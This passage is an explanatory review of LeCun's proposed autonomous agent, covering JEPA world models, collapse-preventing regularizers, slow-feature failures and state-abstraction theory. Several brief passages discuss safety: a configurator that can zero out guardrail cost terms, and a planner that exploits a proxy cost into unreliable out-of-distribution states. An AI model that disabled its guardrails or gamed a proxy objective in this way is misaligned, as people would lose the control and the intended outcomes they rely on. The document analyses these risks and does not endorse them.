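# Learning latent representations and cost functions for autonomous agents: the open problems

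## How an agent with a world model and a cost function chooses its actions

An autonomous agent is a program, often one that controls a robot, that receives observations and selects its own actions in pursuit of an objective. Present systems depend on people to collect and label the training data, write a reward for each task and build a new model when the task changes. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) complained in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that the learning therefore takes place outside the machine. One line of research aims to build agents that learn from video and their own experience, without human labels, which are ratings, categories or comparisons that people attach to data for training.

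The agent learns a compressed description of the world and predicts how its actions would change that description. It then picks the actions whose predicted results have the lowest cost, which is a number the agent tries to make small. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. Researchers have not yet settled which features of the world the description should keep or what the cost should contain.

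The clearest statement of the design is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper that Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and then also chief AI scientist at Meta, posted on OpenReview in June 2022. The paper contains no experiments. LeCun's contribution was to combine existing ideas, most of them from control engineering, cognitive science and earlier machine learning, into one agent, and he claimed little originality for the separate ideas.

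### The parts of the agent

The agent's perception module contains an encoder, a neural network that turns observations, such as camera images, into a list of numbers called the latent representation. The agent uses this list as its description of the world's state. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Self-supervised learning determines this, as the network learns to predict one part of its data from another, with no human annotation.

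The world model is a second network that predicts the next latent representation from the current one and a possible action. LeCun proposes training the encoder and world model together as a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of missing or future data rather than the raw data. A JEPA trained on video doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree by the road. JEPAs need protection against collapse, in which the encoder gives different inputs the same representation, making prediction trivial.

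The present does not determine much of the future. When a car approaches a fork, even a complete description of the car may not be enough to predict whether it will turn left or right. The world model therefore takes another input, the latent variable, which represents what the present does not determine. The model predicts a left turn for one value of this variable and a right turn for another. Despite the similar name, the latent variable is not part of the latent representation.

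The cost module takes a latent representation and returns a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of "discomfort". The planner, which he calls the actor, searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task, for example by directing perception towards screws and nuts during assembly.

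LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that a program can calculate how a small change in a module's input would alter its output and pass this information back through the modules, from the cost to the actions.

### One planning episode

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room. In LeCun's scheme, a planning episode runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current observation x into a latent representation, s[0] = Enc(x).
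2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on, up to some horizon of T steps.
3. The world model predicts the result of the first action, s[1] = Pred(s[0], a[0]), then applies the same calculation to s[1] and a[1], and continues to s[T].
4. The cost module evaluates each predicted state, and the agent adds up the results: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The planner changes the actions so as to lower F. If the modules are smooth enough, it calculates the gradient of F with respect to each action and shifts the actions in the direction that reduces the cost. If the choices are discrete, it can use tree search or dynamic programming. Prediction, evaluation and improvement repeat until the plan stops getting better.
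6. The robot carries out only the first action, or the first few.
7. The memory stores the states and costs, the encoder processes a new observation, and planning starts again.

Prediction errors build up over a long plan. In the last two steps, the agent corrects for them by discarding the rest of the plan and starting from a new observation. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control and have used forms of it for decades. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), the proposal is new in that the agent learns the model that makes the predictions.

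In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The reward comes from the environment, and the agent does not know the formula behind it, so it has to try an action to find out what that action is worth. LeCun's agent has its own cost function, which it can apply to predicted states. If its predictions are accurate enough, it can reject a plan that ends in a fall without having to fall first.

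Planning takes more computation when the future is uncertain. If the latent variable can take k values at each step, a single sequence of T actions leads to k^T possible futures, and the planner has to sample or prune them. It can then minimize the average cost over the sampled futures, or guard against the worst one. LeCun also expects the agent to plan at several levels of detail. In an example from his lectures, a traveller in New York who wants to reach Paris must first get to an airport, and to do that must go down to the street and find a taxi. The lower-level planner treats each high-level "action" as a condition to meet, and any departure from that condition as a cost.

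This kind of planning is slow because each improvement to the plan requires another run of the world model. LeCun therefore adds a policy network that learns to reproduce the planner's choices and can then go from state to action in one pass. He compares planning to slow thinking and the policy network to fast thinking, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described them in people.

### What the cost consists of

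LeCun divides the cost of a state s into an intrinsic cost, IC, and a trainable cost, TC, which he also calls the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The intrinsic cost measures how bad a state is at the moment it occurs. Each term ICᵢ is one basic drive, such as a term that rises when the battery runs low. The critic predicts future intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, training takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that the agent met some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction. More elaborate critics predict a discounted sum of future costs. Such a critic estimates the value function of reinforcement learning with the sign reversed. The value function is the total future reward expected from a state. The configurator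 sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, which determine how much each term counts.

A small example shows what the critic adds. An agent can choose between two plans of three steps. Plan A has intrinsic costs of 1, 1 and 1; plan B has 0, 0 and 5. Over all three steps plan A is better, at 3 against 5. A planner with a horizon of two steps, however, arrives at 2 for plan A and 0 for plan B, and picks plan B. Now suppose a critic has learned to predict the intrinsic cost one step ahead, and the planner adds this prediction for the last state within its horizon. The critic contributes 1 to plan A and 5 to plan B, the totals become 3 and 5, and the planner picks plan A without having simulated the third step at all. (LeCun's formula, read literally, applies the critic at every step and so counts the second step twice. The totals are then 4 and 5, and plan A still wins.)

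The result depends on the critic being roughly right. If it estimated the cost of plan B's third step at less than 3, the planner would switch back to plan B. Replanning can help, because after one step of plan B the high-cost third step falls within the horizon, but only if a lower-cost route is still available from there.

### What stays fixed and what the agent learns

The encoder, world model, critic and policy network all learn, and the planner's search needs no training of its own. But the intrinsic cost must be "immutable", meaning that neither the agent's own learning nor outside interference may change it. LeCun's reason is that the agent's behaviour might otherwise collapse or gradually turn bad. In the extreme case, if training could rewrite the intrinsic cost to reduce it, the easiest solution would be a formula that returns zero for every state, and no action would then be better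 than any other.

The weights are a weak point in this arrangement because the configurator can switch off a safety term by setting its weight to zero, even though the term itself is unchanged. LeCun recognizes part of the problem, warning that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would rather allow flexible adjustment in the critic, but his design still allows simple reweighting of the drives.

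In a later lecture, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) described the cost slightly differently, dividing it into a task objective and guardrail objectives. The task objective is a goal cost, which measures the distance between a predicted state and a given goal state. The guardrail objectives, again immutable, apply to every state along the way. This division makes it easier to see where an instruction enters the system, but someone still has to write the guardrails.

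### How much "without human labels" excludes

Researchers use the phrase "without human labels" for systems that depend on people to very different degrees. The table sets out four.

| What people supply | Where the cost comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No data about the task | The agent's own sensors and predictions | A low battery raises the cost |
| A goal image | The distance between the predicted state and the goal | A photograph of a tidy table |
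| Recordings of human behaviour | A formula under which the recorded behaviour has a low cost | Videos of people loading a dishwasher |
| The data behind another model | That model's judgement of a state | A model that rates how well a camera image fits a written instruction |

Even in the first case, people contribute something, because a designer has chosen the drives and written the formulas. People also select the training data, whereas an infant does not receive a curated collection of videos. Dupoux and colleagues point out that self-supervised learning needs training data and a rule for which part of the data the network has to predict from which, and that both usually require considerable expertise.

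A person can specify a goal by providing an image of it, without rating anything. LeCun gives the example of DINO-WM, which encodes a picture of the target state and searches for actions that bring the predicted representation close to that encoding. This suits goals that a camera can show, but is less useful for requirements such as not waking the baby.

Recorded behaviour contains more information about what people want, though only indirectly. According to LeCun, the agent can either train its policy network to copy an expert's actions, or infer the objective the expert appears to pursue and plan with that, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary video already exists in large quantities, but many robot systems rely on teleoperation, which takes more effort because a person has to steer the robot to supply the exact motor commands.

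The phrase "without human labels" is least accurate when an agent learns its cost from another model's judgements. Nobody labels the agent's own data, but the judging model learned from text and images that people produced, and often from people's ratings of its answers, so the labels enter one stage earlier. A claim that an agent learned its cost without human labels therefore means little unless we know where the judging model's training data came from.

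### What the design leaves open

LeCun lists many details that his proposal does not specify. He does not know whether a hierarchy of JEPAs can learn the intended concepts from video, or which method best limits the information that the latent variable carries. The search for good actions may be very difficult in practice, and he calls the workings of the memory "fuzzy". He considers the configurator the most mysterious part, since the paper gives no method by which it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. Meta AI's earlier summary, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), also listed training the critic as unfinished, but the paper gives at least a simple recipe for this. Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, have since proposed a controller with hardwired rules for switching between modes of learning and acting, but this too is a blueprint rather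 than a working system.

LeCun's 2022 list does not include the content of the intrinsic cost, although he writes in the same paper that its design determines the nature of the agent's behaviour. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that the architecture might lead to the controllable and kind machines LeCun hopes for, but only if somebody first solves a hard technical problem about the intrinsic cost. The objection is strong because a person's wellbeing is much harder to express as a formula than battery charge. A designer will usually have to settle for a proxy cost that only partly matches the real aim, and the planner will then search for whatever makes the proxy small. Some of the plans it considers will lead to out-of-distribution states, meaning states unlike the data on which the models were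 trained, where neither the predictions nor a learned cost is very reliable.

By 2025, LeCun's list of problems to solve included learning cost modules and finding new training objectives that would make self-supervised learning concentrate on "interesting or useful features". The two problems are connected because the cost module receives information about the world only through the latent representation. If the encoder gives a wet floor and a dry floor the same representation, no cost term will make the robot with the cup avoid a spill.

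## What self-supervised training keeps and what it discards

Training determines whether the encoder gives a wet floor and a dry floor different representations. A JEPA is trained to make representations both informative about the observation and easy to predict, and these aims conflict. If the encoder kept every pixel, the world model would have to predict details such as the texture of a carpet and the ripples on a pond, which LeCun considers impossible over longer periods. If it gave every observation the same representation, every prediction would be correct, but the representation would be useless to the agent.

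A network that must give a single prediction of the next image learns to output the average of all the images that might come next, and as Dawid and LeCun explain, this average is blurry. JEPAs predict representations instead because an encoder can leave out the details that differ among those possible images. According to LeCun, the architectures of the encoder and the predictor implicitly determine what counts as predictable and what is discarded.

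### Why prediction alone permits collapse

Let s[t] = Enc(x[t]) be the representation of the observation at time t. The simplest training loss is the squared prediction error:

L_pred = ‖Pred(s[t], a[t]) − s[t+1]‖²

Both the prediction and its target come from networks that are still learning. If the encoder outputs the same vector c for every image, and the predictor also outputs c, the loss is zero. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations still differ but occupy only a small part of the available space.

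Training can also lower the loss in less drastic ways. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by 0.1 and the predictor adjusts, the squared error falls to a hundredth of what it was, although the model has learned nothing new. More generally, *Social-JEPA* (2026) states that once the prediction error is zero, any invertible linear transformation of the representation keeps the error at zero. The prediction loss therefore fixes neither the scale nor the axes of the representation, which matters when an agent measures distances in it.

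Supervised networks and networks that reconstruct their input have an external target, a label or the image itself, so they can't reach zero loss this way. Developers of earlier JEPAs relied on training tricks to avoid this outcome. With a stop-gradient, the training program treats s[t+1] as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. With a teacher–student setup, a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the target. A constant encoder still has zero loss with either trick, but training is less likely to arrive there. Balestriero and LeCun compare designing such safeguards to playing Whac-A-Mole, and note that earlier methods fell to chance-level accuracy without them.

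### Contrastive losses and VICReg

Another remedy is to add something to the loss that becomes large when the encoder collapses. Contrastive methods do this by comparing each true pair of observations with false ones. Let F(x, y) be the prediction error for an observation x and its true successor y, and let ŷ₁ to ŷ_K be observations from elsewhere in the data. The widely used InfoNCE loss is

L = F(x, y) + log[exp(−F(x, y)) + Σₖ exp(−F(x, ŷₖ))]

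With a constant encoder, every error is zero and the loss equals log(K + 1), where K is the number of false observations. For K = 255, that is about 5.5. The loss approaches zero only if the true successor has a low error and all the false observations have high errors. LeCun objects that the loss raises the error only where there is a false observation. In the worst case, the number of false observations needed grows exponentially with the number of components in the representation.

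He prefers methods such as VICReg, which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021. VICReg compares the components of the representation with one another across a batch of training examples, and needs no false pairs. It adds two terms to the prediction loss:

L_var = (1/D) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(sⱼ) + ε))

L_cov = (1/D) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)²

Here D is the number of components, γ is a threshold and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The variance term penalizes any component that hardly changes from one example to the next, so a constant encoder receives the full penalty. An encoder could avoid this penalty by copying one varying number into all its components, but the covariance term penalizes such copies. The covariances are squared because large negative values would otherwise lower the loss. In the version LeCun describes, an additional network called an expander first maps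 the representation to a longer vector, and the covariance term applies to that vector.

Two components can have zero covariance and still depend on each other. Suppose the first component u follows a standard normal distribution, and the second equals u or −u with equal probability. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance terms, yet all the points lie on two crossing lines. Balestriero and LeCun use this X-shaped distribution to argue that variances and covariances are too weak a constraint, and they prove more generally that no finite number of such statistics identifies a distribution.

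### How LeJEPA enforces a Gaussian distribution

LeJEPA pushes the whole distribution of the representations toward an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Directly comparing distributions with hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so Balestriero and LeCun reduce the problem to many one-dimensional comparisons. They call the method sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg).

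At each training step, the program draws M random directions and projects the N representations in the batch onto each of them. This gives N numbers per direction, which it compares with a standard bell curve. A version of a theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies the procedure, since two distributions are identical if their projections agree in every direction. For the comparison itself, Balestriero and LeCun recommend the Epps–Pulley test. It uses the characteristic function, a transform that identifies a distribution completely:

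φₐ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i·t·(a·sₙ))

EP(a) = N ∫ |φₐ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

SIGReg = (1/M) Σₐ EP(a)

The vector a is one of the random directions, exp(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of the standard Gaussian, and w(t) gives less weight to large values of t. If the encoder always outputs zero, φₐ(t) equals 1 for every t. With a batch of 256 and the weighting in LeJEPA's code, EP(a) is then about 105, whereas a sample from the standard Gaussian scores about 1 on average. SIGReg can also detect the X-shaped distribution, because projecting it onto a diagonal sends half of its points exactly to zero.

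The full LeJEPA loss has a single weight, λ:

L = λ·SIGReg + (1 − λ)·L_pred

Balestriero and LeCun mostly tested LeJEPA on still images, which have no next frame, so L_pred measures how far the representations of different crops of a picture lie from the average for its large crops. The method needs no stop-gradient or teacher network. With about 50 image networks of different designs, a simple classifier on top of the learned representations reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs. A large network reached 79% on ImageNet, the standard collection with a thousand classes. This is good evidence that, at least for images, developers can prevent complete collapse without the older tricks.

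### In what sense the Gaussian is optimal

Balestriero and LeCun also argue that the isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution a representation can have. In their setup, a small model called a probe learns to solve a task from the output of a frozen encoder, and the task is unknown when the encoder is trained.

Two representations can contain the same features and have the same total variance but differ in how evenly they spread that variance over their components. The estimation error of an ordinary linear probe grows with the sum of the reciprocals of the component variances, so it is larger for the uneven representation. For two components with variances of 1 and 1, the sum is 2; for variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it is about 10.5. If the probe also penalizes large weights, then for any uneven representation there is some task on which the probe has a larger bias than it would with the even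 one.

This part of the argument requires equal variance but not a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian requirement comes from probes that predict by averaging the labels of nearby examples. Where examples become denser in one direction, most of the neighbours lie on that side and pull the average towards their labels. For a small neighbourhood, the resulting squared bias is proportional to the distribution's Fisher information, which measures how steeply the log density changes. Among all distributions with a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information. For kernel probes, which weight neighbours by distance, the theorem gives an upper bound on the bias.

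"Optimal" therefore means the lowest worst-case risk for a designer who knows nothing about the coming tasks, given a fixed total variance and some smoothness conditions. The linear argument also assumes that both representations contain the same features, so a designer can use it to choose a shape for the representation, but not to decide whether the encoder should record the wet floor.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the target and the method. They argue that natural tasks have structure, so a representation that is best in the worst case may not be best for the tasks people actually have. They also show that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They used gradient descent to search for batches of 256 representations that occupied only part of a 64-dimensional space and still passed the Epps–Pulley test. All the batches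 confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

When the representations fill only r of d dimensions, their variance differs across random directions by an amount that Das and Chaudhari calculate as 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). For 48 of 64 dimensions, this is about 0.010. The sampling noise in a batch of N examples is about 2/N, or 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the test can hardly distinguish this variation from noise. Testing more directions does not help, but increasing the batch to 1,024 does because it reduces the noise to 0.002.

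Das and Chaudhari also measured encoders during normal LeJEPA training, and the effective number of dimensions stayed well below the number available. This measurement matters because a deliberate search for weak spots may find failures that ordinary training would never produce.

In their most informative experiment, Das and Chaudhari split the Gaussian target into separate penalties. In a Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, so they replaced SIGReg with one penalty on the lengths, one on the directions and one on any dependence between the two. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.0%. When they removed the penalty on dependence, the lengths and directions became less independent than under SIGReg, and accuracy rose again, to 81.0%.

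They attribute this to the prediction term. Crops of an ambiguous picture get less similar vectors, and the encoder can reduce the resulting error by making those vectors shorter. A strict Gaussian constraint prevents this. Their final regularizer, PolarReg, allows it, and on the full ImageNet it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in about a fifth of the training epochs. These results come from the inventors' own tests of a new method on photograph classification, so they do not show which distribution suits a robot's world model, but they weaken the claim that bringing the distribution closer to a Gaussian always makes a better encoder.

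### A fixed background and a moving dot

Even a regularizer that prevented every form of collapse would not determine which features the encoder keeps. Suppose, for example, that short video clips show a dot moving over random noise that differs between clips but stays the same within each clip. The encoder has room for only two numbers. Every feature has a variance of 1 across clips, and a tenth of the variance of each dot coordinate is new in every frame, so no predictor can anticipate it. With VICReg's threshold and all weights set to 1, and ε ignored, the losses are as follows.

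| What the encoder stores | Prediction error | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One background pixel, copied twice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two coordinates of the dot | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two different background pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VICReg penalizes the constant and the copy, as intended, but the encoder with the lowest loss records nothing about the dot. Its representation varies fully across clips, and its prediction for the next frame is always right because the background doesn't change within a clip. If the noise were Gaussian, SIGReg wouldn't help, because two independent Gaussian pixels already have the distribution LeJEPA requires.

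Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, demonstrated the problem experimentally. Their 17-frame clips showed a dot in a square. The background was either uniform noise or a photograph, and it either stayed the same or changed in every frame. They trained JEPAs on a million such clips with VICReg and with SimCLR, a contrastive method, then froze the networks and trained a linear probe to recover the dot's position. For comparison, they trained a model that reconstructed the images. They tuned each method separately for every type and brightness of noise.

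All the methods located the dot well without noise. With noise that changed in every frame, both JEPAs did as well as reconstruction or better, and needed no retuning as the noise grew brighter. With fixed background noise, both JEPAs failed, while reconstruction kept working until the noise was about one and a half times as bright as the dot. An extra dot that never moved caused a similar failure.

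In this experiment, the world model received the dot's displacement as its action, so the dot's next position was predictable too. Sobal and colleagues prove that an encoder can reach zero loss by copying the background, but not that every encoder that stores the dot does worse. Training probably favors the background because random noise can fill every component of a large representation, whereas a dot provides only two independent numbers. An encoder that stored those two coordinates and left the other components constant would incur the variance penalty on all the rest.

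Sobal and colleagues called their dataset a toy, but they suspected the same effect in real video, where a JEPA trained on dashboard camera footage might mostly encode the clouds and miss the other cars. They considered training on the differences between frames, which would remove a static background but also any useful information in it. Another method in their comparison, inverse dynamics, trains the encoder so that a network can infer the action from two consecutive frames. It found the dot in every condition, but in a test with three dots it failed to capture useful information beyond the agent.

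The problem is less visible in research on photographs because people choose crops that share the content of interest. In video, the shared content is whatever persists from frame to frame, whether or not it is of interest.

### What later work on distractors has changed

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) summarizes several experiments from 2026 that confirmed the effect in other settings. Karmann and colleagues trained a JEPA world model on the video game Pong and found that it encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the ball. The Enigma Team added a small pattern to its images, which took up most of the representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence but was discarded by the encoder when it changed at every step. Pendharkar tested a visual cue that changed at random and determined which action would earn a reward. A probe could hardly recover the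 cue from the representation, because the reward was not part of the training loss.

Pendharkar's result suggests that a JEPA will discard anything it can't predict, including a traffic light. Levy and colleagues object that this judges each feature in isolation. A traffic light may change unpredictably, but its present colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off. They show mathematically that an ideally trained JEPA selects a set of features S whose present values carry the most information about the next values of the same set:

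maximize I(Y[t](S); Y[t+1](S))

Y[t](S) denotes the joint values of the features in S at time t, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The comparison includes only sets that exactly fill the representation's capacity.

Suppose a light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist's move always follows the colour the light had one step earlier. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's move predicts its own next value, so each feature alone scores 0 bits. Together they score 1 bit, because the light's present colour determines the cyclist's next move. A JEPA may therefore keep the light even though its colour is unpredictable.

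By the same calculation, this helps little against a fixed background. Two background pixels that are each black or white at random, but never change within a clip, also take up 2 bits of capacity. Their current values perfectly predict their later ones, so they score 2 bits and displace the light and the cyclist. Levy and colleagues have explained the slow-feature effect more exactly, and their theory still predicts it.

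Their own experiments used simple artificial image sequences and representations too small to hold every feature. An unpredictable feature, like the traffic light, became easier to recover as they made it more useful for predicting other features. When they strengthened the relationships within one group of features, the encoder could represent that group better and a competing group worse, even though the competing group had not changed. A highly predictable group could still be left out if it needed more capacity than the representation had.

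Developers can use these relationships to steer an encoder. In one test, adding a loss that required the network to reconstruct a single image in the sequence also improved its representation of a feature related to that image. Levy and colleagues also gave the predictor information that it did not have to predict, which strengthened some features and weakened others. Because actions are this kind of information, the researchers suggest that a world model that receives actions will favour the features an agent can influence. The agent's costs determine whether those are the features a task needs.

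Under the theory, whether a feature counts as "slow" also depends on the length of the time step. A ball that crosses the screen in half a second is hard to predict from one second to the next, but easy to predict over a few milliseconds. An encoder may therefore keep a feature at one length of time step and lose it at another. This gives some support to LeCun's idea, which Sobal and colleagues also recommend, of stacking several JEPAs that predict over different periods.

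### Why the latent variable must carry little information

A JEPA can deal with an unpredictable event in two ways. The encoder can give all the possible outcomes the same representation, which removes the event from the agent's description of the world. Alternatively, the world model can keep the event and leave its outcome to the latent variable, z. In training, the outcome is already known, so the program can search for the value of z that gives the best prediction:

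F(x, y) = min over z of ‖s_y − Pred(s_x, z)‖²

Here s_x and s_y are the representations of the present x and the future y.

If z can carry too much information, the calculation becomes meaningless. Suppose z has as many components as s_y. The predictor can then ignore the present and copy z to its output, so the program can get an error of zero for any future, even an impossible one, by setting z equal to s_y. The model can no longer distinguish futures that can follow from the present from those that can't. LeCun calls this a collapse as well, although the encoder may be working perfectly. His training scheme therefore includes a term that minimizes the information in z, so that the predictor has to rely on the present as much as possible.

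He lists four ways of limiting it:

- A discrete variable has a fixed number of values, K. For a given present, at most K representations can then have zero error, and the error rises as the actual outcome moves away from the nearest of them.
- A low-dimensional variable has fewer components than the representation. If it has two components, for example, the possible predictions form at most a two-dimensional surface within the larger space.
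- A sparse variable can have many components, but a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, α Σᵢ |zᵢ|, drives most of them to zero. Each prediction then uses only a few.
- A noisy variable contains deliberate random variation, so the predictor can't use z to transmit an exact copy of the outcome. Variational autoencoders, a common type of generative model, use this method.

These limits suit different kinds of uncertainty, and LeCun does not settle on one. A discrete variable with two values is enough for the car at the fork, but a discrete variable is an awkward way to describe how far a ball will roll. If the limit is too tight, the predictor must average over several outcomes or the encoder must drop the feature that distinguishes them. The limit therefore affects which features the encoder keeps, and someone has to set it before the agent has a task.

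### LeWorldModel

Many of the world models in these studies have no latent variable. One recent example is LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues introduced in 2026 and which applies LeJEPA's regularizer to an agent that acts. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, used it for simulated robots that rearrange blocks, and describe its training with a single loss:

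L = ‖Pred(Enc(x[t]), g(a[t])) − Enc(x[t+1])‖² + λ·SIGReg

The function g turns the action into a form the predictor can process. The encoder and predictor learn together from the start. No separately trained encoder or slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets, so SIGReg alone has to prevent collapse. This method is much simpler than the earlier ones, and the robots used the resulting model to plan.

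Matoses Gimenez and colleagues write that their encoder keeps only what affects the next state. The analysis by Levy and colleagues implies that this is too optimistic, because a feature that affects nothing else can still stay in the representation if its current value predicts its next one. However, the robots probably had little trouble with irrelevant backgrounds. People had removed the background before training by giving the encoder the positions and orientations of the blocks and the state of the robot instead of camera images.

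## Which features an agent needs, and why that depends on its costs

Researchers studied which features an agent can safely ignore long before the first JEPA. They usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a cost c(s, a) for each step. A state abstraction groups states, and the agent treats all the states in a group as one. An encoder that gives wet and dry floors the same representation has put them in one group.

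### When two states can share a representation

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five types of abstraction. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarizes what each type guarantees for planning and for Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience.

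| What the states in a group have in common | Is the best plan for the groups also best in the real environment? | Does Q-learning find the best behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of every action, and its probability of leading to each group | Yes | Yes |
| The total cost of every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The total cost of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
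| The best action and its total cost | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

An abstraction of the kind in the first row is model-preserving. If states s and t share a group, then c(s, a) = c(t, a) for every action a, and for every group G

Σ P(s′|s, a) = Σ P(s′|t, a), summed over all s′ in G

Researchers also call this relation bisimulation. A designer who knows the costs and the transition probabilities can check it directly. The next three rows describe value-preserving abstractions, which often allow larger groups. But the designer has to solve the planning problem before finding groups with the same optimal values, and the abstraction was meant to make that problem easier. Walsh and colleagues accept this extra computation if the agent can reuse the groups in later tasks.

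The policy-preserving abstraction in the last row keeps the best action in each state, but it can lose the distance to the goal. Suppose that two corridors lead to a charger, one in two steps and the other in a hundred. The best action in both is to walk on, so all their states may share a group. An agent at the entrance then can't tell which corridor is shorter.

### A door and a lamp

Suppose a room has a door that is open or shut and a lamp that is on or off. At each step, a robot can push the door to open or shut it, press a switch to turn the lamp on or off, or wait. The robot incurs the cost of its current state at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so later costs count for less. The table gives the lowest total cost from each state under three conditions.

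| State | A shut door costs 1 | A lit lamp costs 1 | A shut door costs 1, and the robot can't find the handle in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, lamp on | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Door open, lamp off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door shut, lamp on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door shut, lamp off | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |

Under the first condition, merging the lamp states is harmless because the robot still knows when to push the door. Under the second, merging them makes the plan fail, because the robot should press the switch only if the lamp is on, but its representation is the same either way. If it always waits, a lit lamp adds 1 to the cost at every step, for a total of 10 instead of 1. If it always presses the switch, the lamp keeps turning on and off.

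The third cost function doesn't include the lamp, but the lamp still matters because the robot needs light to open the door. A designer therefore needs to know both the cost formula and how the environment works to identify the relevant features.

Exact matches are rare outside such examples, since two camera images of the same room always differ a little. The bisimulation metric, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced in 2004, measures how far two states are from meeting the model-preserving condition:

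d(s, t) = max over a of [ |c(s, a) − c(t, a)| + γ·W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. W is calculated using d as the distance between states, so the formula is recursive. A program can compute d by starting with d = 0 for every pair of states and applying the formula until the values stop changing.

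Under the first condition, d is 0 for two states that differ only in the lamp. Under the second, their costs differ by 1, and the difference persists whenever the robot takes the same action in both. This gives d = 1 + 0.9d, so d is 10. The lowest total costs of two states always differ by at most d. Here they differ by only 1, because a robot in the lit room would turn the lamp off, whereas the metric compares the same action in both rooms. An encoder that reproduces these distances therefore separates states whose lowest total costs differ, but it may also keep distinctions that the agent doesn't need.

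### Costs need features, and features need costs

All these criteria include the cost. But in LeCun's agent, the cost module reads only the latent representation, so the designer needs to know the cost to choose the features and needs the features to write or train the cost. Dawid and LeCun want the representation to be task-agnostic, but write in the same text that an agent usually has to predict only the details that matter for its task.

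The circularity causes less trouble if a cost is available during training. A battery sensor, for example, provides a number that the training program can use to shape the encoder. The difficulty arises when the task is chosen after training. An encoder trained for the first cost in the table may have discarded information about the lamp. If someone later asks the robot to save electricity, no cost function applied to the old representation can recover that information.

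Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply similar reasoning to the world model. To evaluate a policy π, a planner repeatedly updates an estimate v of the value of each state:

T(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ·v(s′)]

The action a comes from π, and the reward r and next state s′ come from the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same T for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will compute the same values with either model. For instance, if every v depends only on the door, a model that predicts the door correctly but always predicts a dark room is as useful as a perfect one. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's program for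 board and video games.

The designer still has to know which policies and functions the planner will use, and each addition can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues derive a formula for the upper limit on the number of free parameters in the transition table. In an environment with four states and three actions, if the policies cover all the actions, each additional independent function lowers that limit by 12, so four functions leave only the true table. They also prove that only a perfect model is value-equivalent for all policies and all functions together, which means that an agent prepared for every possible cost can't simplify its model.

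### Why a more accurate model can control worse

Developers usually train a world model to fit its data as closely as possible, whatever the agent will use it for. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such a model may include irrelevant aspects of the environment. Modeling them takes up capacity that the task may need.

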